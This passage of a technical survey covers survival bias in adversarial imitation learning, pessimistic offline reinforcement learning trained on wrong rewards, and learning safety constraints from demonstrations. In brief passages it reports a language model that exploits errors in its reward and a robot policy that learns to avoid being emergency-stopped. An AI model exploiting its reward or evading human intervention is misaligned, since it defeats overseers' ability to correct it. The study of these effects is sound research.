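Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), by Kostrikov and colleagues, learns a value for termination. It adds an *absorbing state*, which the robot enters after a termination and never leaves. Each state includes an indicator that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. DAC appends the absorbing state to both the expert's and the learner's episodes, so the discriminator can learn whether being in it is typical of the expert. If the learned reward there is r, the discounted return after the last real step is γr/(1 − γ) instead of zero.

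The three-state task shows why this helps. Suppose the discriminator also counts the steps after the episode ends, each weighted by its discount. D is then about 0.505 in the absorbing state, where each step earns 0.70. The expert's path reaches that state two steps earlier than the path with the loop, and the same reward formula that failed before now gives the expert's path the higher return, 70.0 against 69.0.

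In the Kuka tasks, DAC learned quickly from the same kind of noisy human demonstrations. It also works for robots that should not fall. An expert that never falls provides no examples of the absorbing state, but the learner falls often, so the discriminator learns to classify that state as the learner's and gives it a low D. The courier company's log had no crashes left to learn from, but in a simulator the learner produces crashes itself, and their absence from the demonstrations is evidence that the expert avoids them.

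DAC adds the absorbing state only after a true termination, so the data must record whether each episode terminated or reached its time limit. If an engineer added the absorbing state whenever a demonstration reached its time limit, the discriminator would learn that expert walkers end their episodes, and a fall would look like expert behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how to compute the value of the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues found the closed formula γr/(1 − γ) much less stable in practice than letting the algorithm estimate the value step by step. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a closed formula to make training more stable. *LS-IQ* (2023) also computes the value exactly, for methods that learn long-run values directly and infer the reward from them. *RAPID* (2025) applies this approach to drones whose flights end at a goal or in a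 collision. It uses the formula for absorbing states and step-by-step estimates for all other states, and reports a significant gain in stability.

Jena and colleagues raise the more serious objection that DAC uses one absorbing state for every kind of ending. A drone enters it whether it arrives or crashes. If successful demonstrations make that state valuable, a drone that crashes receives the same value. The discriminator can still give the last step before a crash a low reward, but at γ = 0.99 the time in the absorbing state carries 99 times as much weight as that step.

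The experiments used small grid worlds, with 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. The first two tasks end only when the agent reaches the goal. The others can also end in failure, for example when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives the share of test runs that succeeded.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | DAC | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
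| Locked door and key | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Go to the red door (of four) | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Red door, then blue door | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Avoid the lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With four doors, DAC did about as well as an agent that opens one at random. The comparison is less reliable because the researchers wrote their own version of DAC, which learned only from its latest runs whereas the original reuses old ones, and because they repeated each training run only three times. But the problem they describe follows from DAC's design. The obvious fix is to give each kind of ending its own absorbing state, provided the simulator reports which kind occurred.

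### Rewards of either sign

Jena and colleagues recommend the alternative in the last column of the table, the reward log D − log(1 − D). Because this reward can be positive or negative, a detour that mixes expert and non-expert steps no longer produces a net gain. They show that with an idealised discriminator, where the reward is R for the expert's action and −R for any other, neither looping nor quitting early can yield a higher return than the expert's path. The method needs no absorbing state and no change to the simulator.

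A real discriminator is less balanced. Averaged over the learner's own steps, this reward equals the average of log(p_E/p_L), which is negative unless the learner matches the expert exactly, when it is zero. For example, if the expert chooses left 80% of the time and the learner chooses left and right equally often, the average is 0.5 × ln 1.6 + 0.5 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.22. An imperfect learner therefore loses a little reward on an average step and can stop the loss by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had already seen this happen early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps.

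The effect is large on walking robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated tasks, with five expert demonstrations per task. The scores for the three formulas discussed here are below, where 1 is roughly expert level.

| Task | Can an episode end early? | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
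| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The table supports a different reading from Wang's conclusion that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagined. Wang bases that conclusion on the positive reward having worked in every task. But the choice of formula made almost no difference in the eight tasks where episodes always run to full length. In the four where a fall ends the episode, whether the robot learned anything depended on the formula. Those four tasks all require the robot to stay upright, so survival bias favors the correct behavior, unlike in the Kuka tasks.

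Other results from the same study complicate this a little. With a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, the reward formula that can be positive or negative did very well on BipedalWalker. A reward of e^D, which is at least 1 per step even for the least expert-like behaviour, failed on Ant and did poorly on Hopper and Walker2d. A survival bonus can evidently be large enough to outweigh the incentive to imitate the demonstrations.

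### What an ending gives away

DAC and the two-sided reward both try to stop the formula from favouring long or short episodes. The developers of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, argue that this leaves a bigger problem, because whoever designs the rule for ending an episode knows what the task is. If episodes end when Hopper falls, the learner gets information that falling matters, whether or not the demonstrations show it. In the developers' view, the DAC repair "merely ensures that different algorithms are all able to equally exploit the information leak".

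They claim that some popular benchmarks reduce to learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a point for each step until the pole tips over. Any constant positive reward gives the same optimal policy. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward gives the optimal policy. Jena and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the claim. They fixed D at 0.5, which makes log D a constant negative reward, and used no demonstrations. The agent trained on log D solved the empty room in every run and the locked-door task in 25% of runs. The claim is only partly true for Hopper, where an agent trained on the constant reward reached a third of expert performance and the rest depends on moving forward well.

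The developers solve this by making all episodes equally long, so a robot that falls lies on the floor until time runs out. The constant part of the reward then adds the same amount to every episode, and the learner has to find out from the demonstrations that lying on the floor is bad. A companion project, seals, provides fixed-length versions of many standard tasks. GAIL and similar algorithms cannot be trained in imitation by default when episode lengths vary. This restriction does not apply to behaviour cloning, which treats each step separately and so cannot exploit the length of an episode.

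Users can switch the check off, and the documentation lists three cases in which that may be reasonable:

- studying the bias itself
- checking that the software still runs on such tasks
- tasks where the ending rule is trivial compared with the goal, such as a robot hand that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episodes end if the robot falls over

In the last case the developers still want researchers to disclose the leak.

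This is mainly an argument about benchmarks. A company training a real robot may have a good fall detector and no reason to ignore it. But a robot that stays upright with the detector's help gives the company no evidence that the method can learn from demonstrations to avoid a danger that no sensor detects.

### Imitation benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Some current benchmarks still leak information about the reward through episode length. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) fixed episodes at 1,000 steps for the walking robots, following the advice of the developers of the *imitation* library. For MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, they kept variable lengths because fixing them made performance much worse. The reward functions log D and log D − log(1 − D) did poorly on those games. Chirra and colleagues write that this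 is probably because mostly negative rewards encourage agents to end episodes early.

This bears on the study's main result. A language model proposed 200 reward formulas, and the researchers selected the one whose trained policy came closest to the expert on the MinAtar version of Space Invaders. The selected formula's reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it never penalises the agent, and a search on a game with variable episode lengths could be expected to favour a reward that encourages survival. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the formula also beat GAIL's positive reward and two other formulas with the same range, and it had a higher average score than the older formulas on the robot tasks, where episode length is fixed.

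*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its method on CartPole, MountainCar, Hopper and Walker2d, among others, and reports that it recovered the expert's reward in CartPole within one episode. If the episodes end when the pole falls, as they do in the standard version, a learner could achieve this by getting the sign of the per-step reward right.

It is not always clear whether an ending rule caused an agent's behaviour. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) is a benchmark based on a table game in which each player moves a peg with a magnet. Its GAIL agent hovered passively near the centre and scored 1.14 goals for each one it conceded, against 1.05 for behaviour cloning. Survival bias could explain the passive play, but the agent also ended more episodes than the cloned policy by dropping its peg into a goal, which is the opposite of what survival bias would cause. The paper suggests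 that the discriminator may have distinguished expert from learner by the size of their movements alone.

Fixing the episode length makes the learner spend time in states it can't recover from, but how much this hurts varies. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) removed forced termination from Hopper in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the algorithms receive the true reward. Two of the algorithms scored about as well as before, while a third algorithm struggled.

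Engineers who want a working robot often set the value of survival by hand. *HuMBLE* (2026), on humanoid robots, adds a constant reward per step to keep the total positive and discourage early endings. *T-GMP* (2026) combines a learned reward for natural movement with a fixed penalty of −200 for termination. *MimicKit* (2025), a motion-imitation framework, uses four values for the flag that marks an episode's end, so that users can penalise failures, reward successes and treat time limits as neither. These are sensible choices, but such a robot's aversion to falling comes from a number an engineer chose and is not a value it learned from people.

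A fixed bonus also has an unpredictable effect when the discriminator changes. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) notes that a stronger discriminator distinguishes more of the learner's steps from the demonstrator's and gives lower rewards, which weakens the incentive to survive. Its method adjusts the bonus during training to compensate. Without this adjustment, differences in the incentive to survive would confound a comparison of two discriminators.

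The same bias can arise without a discriminator. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, train a policy to incur lower costs than the demonstrator, and found that it sometimes learned to end episodes early. In their example every state costs 10 except successful completion, which costs nothing. A demonstration that succeeds after four costly states totals 40, a slower success totals 60, and a run that fails in its third state totals only 30. They correct this by padding short runs with a fixed cost up to a chosen length. If the padding costs 10 per step and the length is seven, the failed run rises to 70 and becomes the worst of the three. But the rule applies to every short run, so the quick success rises to 60 and loses its advantage over the slow one. (Pessimistic learners that work from fixed records can also profit from early endings, for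 a different reason.)

Ending an episode can affect what a policy learns even when the added reward is zero. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can press an emergency stop while a robot works. The researchers fine-tuned a policy with the extra reward fixed at zero, but treated each stop as a termination. The policy learned to avoid being stopped, and its task success rate collapsed. They now handle a stop the way reinforcement-learning software handles a time limit, so the episode ends but the algorithm still estimates the value of what would have come next.

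*Arrive and Survive* (2026) deals with a related error in robots that learn to reach goals without demonstrations. The underlying method uses recorded futures to estimate which goals a robot tends to reach from a given state. If many runs fail soon after that state, the recorded futures come disproportionately from the runs that lasted, and the method overestimates the chance of reaching a goal. This is like treating Wald's 380 returning aircraft as the whole force. The paper corrects the estimate for the share of the future that failure removes, using only a signal for whether each run failed. It still treats a run that reaches its time limit without failing as having survived, just as the analyst of the 3-minute loading-bay recordings did.

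## Offline learning with the wrong reward on records that stop at failure

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner has to find a good policy from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. Unlike the simulated robots of the previous section, it can't try actions and fail. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found many cases where leaving failures out of the log helped the learner avoid them, contrary to what one would expect. The learners did so because the recordings stopped at failure, even when every reward in the log was wrong.

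### Pessimism about unrecorded actions

Suppose a log contains 1,000 tries of one action, with an average reward of 0.8, and a single try of another that happened to earn 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest recorded average will choose the second. An offline learner can't try that action again to find out whether the result was luck. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of an action when the log has little data about it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the log covers well, even if the log covers other policies badly.

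Li and colleagues illustrate their result with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as ordinary planning with a penalty for uncertainty. PEVI works backwards from the last time step. If the log contains an action n times in a given state, its estimated value is

Q(s, a) = average of (reward + value of the next state) − k/√n,

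where k sets the strength of the pessimism. An action that the log never shows gets a value V_min, which is lower than any total the agent could actually earn.

V_min matters most where a recording stops early. The log contains no action from the final state, so a pessimistic learner assigns V_min to every action there. It therefore scores the steps after a recording ends as worse than anything in the log, whereas the imitation learners in the previous section implicitly scored them as zero.

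### The lava gridworld

The example is a five-by-five grid in which an agent has 20 moves to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, -1 for touching lava, and -0.01 for every other move. Once the agent reaches the key, it stays there without further penalty until time runs out.

The log contains 500 episodes. In 400 identical episodes, the agent walks into the lava and the recording stops. In the other 100, it takes the best route to the key and stays there for the remaining moves.

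A plain imitator, which takes the most common action in each state, goes into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI scores 0.92, the best possible, even when the researchers replace every reward in the log with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward.

The negated rewards are the most surprising case, because the log now has a reward of 1 for lava and −1 for the key. Suppose k = 1 and the lava episodes stop after five moves. Those moves earn 1.04 in negated reward but leave the agent in a state with no recorded action and 15 moves to go, where the researchers' formula sets V_min to −17. The total is about −16. The route to the key earns −0.92 and loses at most 0.1 per move to the uncertainty penalty, for a total of about −3, so PEVI chooses the key.

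This log is an easy case because it contains only two different episodes, and only one of them lasts 20 moves. Any learner that tries to stay within the recordings will therefore reach the key. Deleting the 400 lava episodes would also have made the plain imitator copy the best route. The example shows how the mechanism works, but it is not evidence that real logs are structured this way.

### Maximising a reward without leaving the data

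Li and colleagues prove a general version. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the data never contain action a in state s, and 0 if they do. Write V_r(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under reward function r. Given any reward r̃, right or wrong, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0.

In words, it earns as much of the given reward as it can without ever leaving the data. The researchers call this tendency the *survival instinct*. (It comes from pessimism, whereas the survival bias of the previous section comes from a reward formula that is always positive.)

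The constraint overrides the reward because the agent can gain only a limited amount by leaving the data. If each reward lies between −1 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 2H, so a penalty of 2H + 1 for leaving the data outweighs any possible gain. For 20 moves, that penalty is 41. Nobody has to add it to the log, because a pessimistic learner already allows for unrecorded actions being that bad.

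Whether the result is any good depends on the data. Suppose that every policy which approximately solves the constrained problem earns nearly as much true reward as the best policy π*, with a shortfall of about ε at most. Li and colleagues call such data positively biased, to the degree 1/ε. Their theorem says that the learned policy π̂ then satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι),

where r is the true reward and ι is an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. For episodes of fixed length, ι also limits the probability that the agent ever leaves the data. The theorem assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does. Under that assumption, the learner can succeed either because the reward is right or because staying within the data is enough.

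Records from an optimal demonstrator meet the second condition because the only way to stay within them is to copy the demonstrator. Records also meet it if they have *length bias*, meaning that the longer episodes are also the better ones. This happens when someone stops each episode that starts to go wrong, or when the robot's falls end the recording.

The constraint applies to the whole episode, and plain imitation fails to satisfy it. In the gridworld, the imitator takes only recorded actions, but they lead to a place where the recordings stop.

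### Scores with zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They used 15 datasets of simulated walking and running robots from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another benchmark. The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC, one of the two tested algorithms that the theorem covers. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour.

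| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Plain imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
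| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |

In the medium Hopper data, a mediocre policy hops forward until it falls, so an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The recorded robot lasted 457 steps on average. The ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards lasted at least 997 of the 1,000 steps, longer than the agent trained on the true reward, which averaged 808.

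HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. Learners trained with the wrong rewards did about as well as imitation on the medium data, but much worse on the medium-expert mixture. This is because expert and mediocre running both stay within the mixture's data, and the learner had no basis for choosing between them.

On the medium-replay data, which come from many different policies, agents trained with wrong rewards still beat imitation on Hopper and Walker2d but fell well short of agents trained with the true reward. With negated rewards, PSPI, the other algorithm that the theorem covers, trained a Hopper agent that stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0. Hopper earns a point per step for staying up, so this is about what the agent would score without moving forward. In the medium data, the recorded ways of staying up involve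 hopping forward. The replay data apparently also contain ways that don't, so the agent learned to stay up without learning to hop forward.

Results on Meta-World were also mixed. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 83% to 92% of the time with wrong rewards, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% for imitation. On a bin-picking task, imitation succeeded 72% of the time and ATAC only 41% even with the true reward, so a wrong reward could not be the main problem there.

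These results look more practical than they are because the researchers used a simulator to choose the algorithms' settings. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they tried up to four settings that affect pessimism, ran the resulting agents in the simulator and kept the setting that performed best. On the medium Hopper data, they chose a value of 100 for ATAC with zero rewards and 1 with negated rewards. The experiments show that a suitable setting often exists, but a company with only a log and an unreliable reward could not find it this way.

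To measure how much a dataset helps, Li and colleagues propose

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0),

where J* is the estimated best true return and the other terms are the true returns after training on each wrong reward. With J* set to 100 and ATAC's scores, this gives about 12 for the medium Hopper data, 1.9 for its replay data and 1.7 for medium HalfCheetah. If even the worst wrong reward produces expert performance, the estimate is infinite.

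The measure is useful for checking whether an algorithm scores well on a benchmark because of something its data would have provided anyway. But it requires a simulator that reports true returns, and the estimate depends on the algorithm. For the medium Walker2d data, it is 3.7 with ATAC and about 1 with CQL, another of the five algorithms.

CQL failed there partly because the researchers had removed the final step of every fall from the data, as they did in all the wrong-reward tests on Hopper and Walker2d. Even with the true reward, CQL's score dropped from 81.4 on the ordinary data to 2.1 when those steps were removed.

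### How the log marks an ending

The researchers removed those steps because marking a fall as a termination implicitly adds an absorbing state, so an offline learner would treat falling over as staying within the data. Without the final step, the recording stops before the fall.

For Meta-World, they did the opposite, adding a termination mark when the arm achieved its goal, which made success an absorbing state, and letting failed runs time out after 500 steps. They note that without that mark, all the runs would be equally long and the data would generally have no positive bias.

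The learners were given the wrong rewards, but their records still distinguished failure from success. Someone who knew the task had ended the records at falls and represented successes as states where the agent could stay. Imitation learners get much the same information from the rule for ending an episode. This information is easy to provide, since whoever prepares a log often knows how each run ended, but it is still feedback about what people want.

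In the courier company's log, it matters whether staff delete a failed run or cut it short. If they delete the crashed runs, the remaining 242 still cover the loading bay thoroughly, so pessimism hardly lowers the bay's value.

Suppose instead that staff keep each crashed run up to the impact, 3 minutes in, and that the final state shows a damaged robot. Then 10% of the bay runs end in a state with no recorded action. Ignoring the small uncertainty penalty, the estimated value of the bay becomes 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−3 + V_min), which is worse than the safe route's −10 when V_min is below −52. A learner that pessimistic would avoid the bay even though the log contains no penalty for crashing.

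This only works if the final state looks different from ordinary driving. If the last frame shows a robot in a normal position in the bay, the 242 successful runs continue from the same position, so the data has no gap there. Lava squares and a badly tilted Hopper are easy to tell apart from safe states, but the final state before a crash caused by something the sensors miss would look like a safe one.

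### Removing unsafe steps before training

The theorem suggests a simple approach to safety, which is to train only on data from safe states. If some safe policy can stay within those states, the learned policy will probably visit only safe states. The demonstrator does not need to have been safe, because an engineer can remove the unsafe steps afterwards. Li and colleagues think this could help where collecting examples of failure would be unethical, such as in medicine or in teaching a system not to produce hateful speech.

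They tested the idea on 16 datasets of simulated vehicles, in which unsafe steps carry a cost. They removed every step with a cost above zero and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared the results with those of the best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset, which learned from the full data with the costs included. A policy counted as safe if its normalised cost was at most 1.

By that standard, ATAC was safe on nine datasets, PSPI on six and the specialised algorithms on seven. This is a good result for a simple filter, though the researchers call it preliminary and used three training runs per setting.

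The filter failed on all four tasks in which the vehicle must drive in circles, with ATAC's costs between 2.8 and 6.0. Li and colleagues suggest that a safe policy is hard to learn from these data, since other methods struggled as well. But the best specialised algorithm, which had learned from the violations that the filter removed, had costs of only 0.7 to 2.5 on the same tasks and met the limit on one. On these tasks, the violations may have contained information that the safe steps did not, though other differences between the algorithms could also explain the gap.

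### When the missing records favour the wrong behaviour

Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a dataset can also conflict with what the user wants, in which case even a correct reward would not produce the right behaviour. They add that a pessimistic learner can pick up social biases from its data, and that new reward labels would not easily correct these biases.

The courier company could create this problem by deleting every delivery that takes more than 8 minutes because it considers slow runs a waste of time. This would remove all the safe-route runs. If the log still contains the crashes, each with its true penalty of 100, the learner correctly values the loading bay at about −15, but it values the safe route at V_min and so sends the robot through the bay. The theorem doesn't rule out this error, because the log no longer covers the best policy.

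*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends pessimism for self-driving cars because it avoids risky manoeuvres that were not sufficiently tested in the training data. Pessimism also avoids careful manoeuvres that are missing from the data.

Cautious runs can also go missing without anyone deleting them. The project's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, points out that people often stop and reset a robot that is clearly making no progress. If the robot is stuck, stopping it helps ensure that longer recordings are the better ones. But a robot waiting for a forklift to pass is also making no progress. If operators stop those runs, the learner will treat waiting as an action that leads outside the data.

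Recordings that stop at success cause a different error. Suppose the gridworld's recordings stopped when the agent reached the key, without marking it as a place to stay, and the log also contained 100 identical episodes in which the agent circled harmlessly for all 20 moves. With zero rewards and k = 1, circling would be worth about −2 and the route to the key about −13, so the learner would avoid the key. It would also avoid the key with the true rewards, because the researchers' formula sets V_min even lower for them.

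Li and colleagues discuss a milder form of this problem, in which some failed runs last as long as the successful ones. One of their solutions cuts the failed runs one step short, so that only successful runs reach full length. This again requires knowing which runs succeeded.

### Later tests with wrong rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had independently found that zero or constant rewards often worked about as well as true ones on standard offline benchmarks. They found that the reward mattered when the data was highly varied or came from several tasks, which fits the medium-replay results.

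A later test was less favourable. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, trained TD3+BC, an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with imitation, on constant and on random rewards. On the medium Hopper data, it scored 36.5 with constant rewards and 49.0 with random ones, better than imitation at 30.0 but worse than the true reward at 59.3. The pattern was the same on medium Walker2d. Over all 13 datasets, however, both did worse than imitation, with totals of 468 for constant rewards and 318 for random ones, compared with 616 for imitation and 1,026 for the true reward.

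The results differ most on expert data, where staying within the records should be enough. On expert HalfCheetah data, training with constant and random rewards scored 10.9 and 13.5, while imitation scored 105.2. All five of Li and colleagues' algorithms had reached expert level there with wrong rewards.

The most likely reason is that TD3+BC was not pessimistic enough. Sestini and colleagues used one fixed setting for the balance between reward and imitation, whereas Li and colleagues tuned theirs for each wrong reward. TD3+BC also rescales its value estimates to a fixed average size before weighing them against imitation. If the rewards contain no information, this rescaling can magnify errors in the estimates. The result shows that a common offline algorithm can fail badly with a wrong reward, even on expert data. It doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only sufficiently pessimistic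 learners.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that, on scheduling problems, learners trained on more varied, random solutions could outperform learners trained on narrower sets of better ones. The advantage shrank or reversed when the recorded trajectories were incomplete or the reward no longer matched the objective. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that varied data make a wrong reward more harmful.

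Any protection from pessimism may also end once the learner starts to collect new data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter language model trained first on fixed preference data and then online. The paper reports that the more conservative the offline training was, the more the model later exploited errors in its reward, although offline theory would predict the opposite.

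## Safety constraints inferred from demonstrators who do not fail

An engineer can delete unsafe steps from a log only if someone has labelled them. Often nobody has, and careful demonstrators may not have taken any unsafe steps. With inverse constraint learning, researchers try to infer from such demonstrations what the demonstrators were avoiding.

### Rewards that the expert declined

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) begin *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* with a household example. Someone who asks a friend to make toast expects the friend not to break any plates, and doesn't need to say so. A robot could infer this rule from how people behave in the kitchen.

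As in the earlier grid example, the learner compares the most rewarding behaviour with what the expert did. If the fastest way to make toast knocks over a stack of plates and the expert took longer to go round them, the learner infers that something ruled out the faster way. Kim and colleagues frame this as a game in which two players alternate. The policy player finds the most rewarding policy that the current constraint allows. The constraint player then picks a new constraint that penalises the policies found so far as heavily as possible relative to the expert's behaviour.

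If the true constraint is among the candidates, one of the constraints found through the game between the learner and the constraint player provably leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. The learned constraint can still be wrong. A learner that explores widely reaches almost every state, and the constraint player then does best by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. For example, a robot given demonstrations of making toast might learn never to open the fridge, because making toast doesn't require it.

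Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. For example, people open the fridge when they cook dinner, so a learner that also sees them cook has evidence that opening it is allowed. The paper's proof that the constraint can be recovered exactly requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must have been able to get more reward by breaking the constraint. On a grid of 25 squares with four moves, that means 100 policies. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems.

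### Failure and inevitable failure

Even demonstrators who visited every safe state would leave another ambiguity, because they would avoid both failures and the states from which failure is inevitable. Consider a car driving straight at a wall on a dry road, where it can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so at 10 m/s the driver must start braking at least 10 m from the wall. A car still doing 10 m/s at 6 m hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. A careful driver will never be in that position or hit the wall, so their demonstrations don't show which of the two is the failure.

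Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that safe demonstrations cannot separate the two. The *failure set* F contains the states where failure has already happened. The *inevitable-failure set*, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube of F, contains those states and also every state from which failure can no longer be avoided. Their lemma compares two experts who want to maximise the same performance measure:

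- one who must never enter F
- one who must never enter the inevitable-failure set

The lemma states that the same policies are best for an expert who must avoid F and for one who must avoid the larger inevitable-failure set. A policy that enters the larger set will enter F, so avoiding F requires avoiding the larger set. Since F is part of the larger set, avoiding the larger set also avoids F. Both experts therefore choose from the same policies.

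This holds for any performance measure, so adding more tasks doesn't help. A driver who only wants to avoid hitting the wall and a driver who follows the rule "stay at least v²/10 metres away" drive identically. A single labelled crash would distinguish the two, because it would show a car at full speed 6 m and then 3 m from the wall, undamaged until it hit.

The proof needs a qualification when wind or other disturbances can affect the system, because Qadri and colleagues then count a state as doomed if the worst possible disturbance would cause a failure. An expert who relies on ordinary weather might pass through such a state unharmed, in which case the two problems would no longer be equivalent.

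Their theorem identifies what an ideal learner would recover. In the first round of the game there is no constraint, and the learner's policy is random enough to visit every state. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. If the learner spends a share ρ_L(s) of its time in state s and the expert spends ρ_E(s), the best classifier gives that state a score of log(ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s)). A state where the learner spends 2% of its time and the expert spends 1% scores 0.69. If the expert never visits a state, its score is infinite, and the theorem shows that this happens for exactly the states in the inevitable-failure set.

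The theorem assumes that the learner solves each step perfectly and that the constraint can take any form. It also assumes that the expert, though otherwise optimal, behaves randomly enough to visit every safe state sometimes, which is the assumption least likely to hold. Qadri and colleagues accept that this is difficult to guarantee and suggest pooling tasks, as Kim and colleagues do. With a limited number of demonstrations, the learner will also give an infinite score to safe states that no demonstrator visited. In the best case, therefore, the learner forbids only the inevitable-failure set, and a real learner will usually forbid more.

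The test of this result used a simulated car that had to get around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car had an agile version and a sluggish one, and a disturbance could push either at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile car facing the obstacle could back away at 0.9, but the sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1, so it had to keep further away. The learner received about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and goals.

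The obstacle, which is the failure set, was the same for both cars, but the learned constraint was larger for the sluggish one. Its shape resembled the inevitable-failure set, which the researchers had computed independently using the known obstacle and dynamics. The agile car can nearly always escape, so its inevitable-failure set is almost the same as the obstacle, and its learned constraint looked like the obstacle too. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which gave the impression that these methods recover the failure set itself. The evidence that the learned constraint matches the inevitable-failure set is mainly visual, because the paper labels its accuracy scores as comparisons with the obstacle.

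### A constraint learned on a dry road

The difference between the sets matters when the dynamics change. On ice, the same car might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 50 m to stop from 10 m/s. The inevitable-failure set would then extend five times as far from the wall, even though the wall has not moved.

Suppose an engineer uses the dry-road rule, "stay at least v²/10 metres away", as a fixed test of whether the car is safe. On ice, a car doing 10 m/s at 12 m from the wall passes this test. Even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at about 8.7 m/s.

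The rule works better if the car plans ahead with a correct model of the ice. The planner searches for a way to drive that never breaks the dry-road rule, which on ice requires the car to start braking at 50 m. Qadri and colleagues analyse this second use and find that a policy optimised again for the new dynamics is at worst too cautious. In the wall example, the policy is not too cautious, but a car that follows a rule learned on ice would be too cautious on a dry road.

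| Rule learned on | Car drives on | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Distance the fixed test accepts | Distance at which a planner starts braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | Ice | 50 m | 10 m | 50 m |
| Ice | Dry road | 10 m | 50 m | 50 m |

The planner needs to know the braking power on ice, which an engineer may not have measured. Qadri and colleagues compare this to the difference between a reward and the long-run value of a state. A reward can be carried over to a new setting, whereas a value already includes the consequences of acting in the old one. But learning the inevitable-failure set saves computation as long as the dynamics stay the same.

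To recover the failure set itself, they propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. This should work if at least one of the systems is very agile. Combining the dry road with the ice would only give the dry-road rule, because every state it forbids is also forbidden on ice. To get closer to the failure set, the engineer would need a car with much better brakes, and the result would still include that car's stopping distance.

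### When a constraint hides the reward

If the reward is also unknown, the constraint makes the reward harder to infer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem when the learner already knows the expert's constraints. They call a constraint *active* when the expert is at its limit.

Their example has one state and two actions, worth 0 and 2. An expert who follows the noisy choice rule described earlier, with β = 1, would take the better action 88% of the time. A safety rule caps that action at 75%, so the expert takes it 75% of the time. A learner that ignores the cap infers from the log-odds, ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10, that the better action is worth 1.10 more than the other. A learner that accounts for the cap can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10, since any larger difference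 would lead to the same behaviour.

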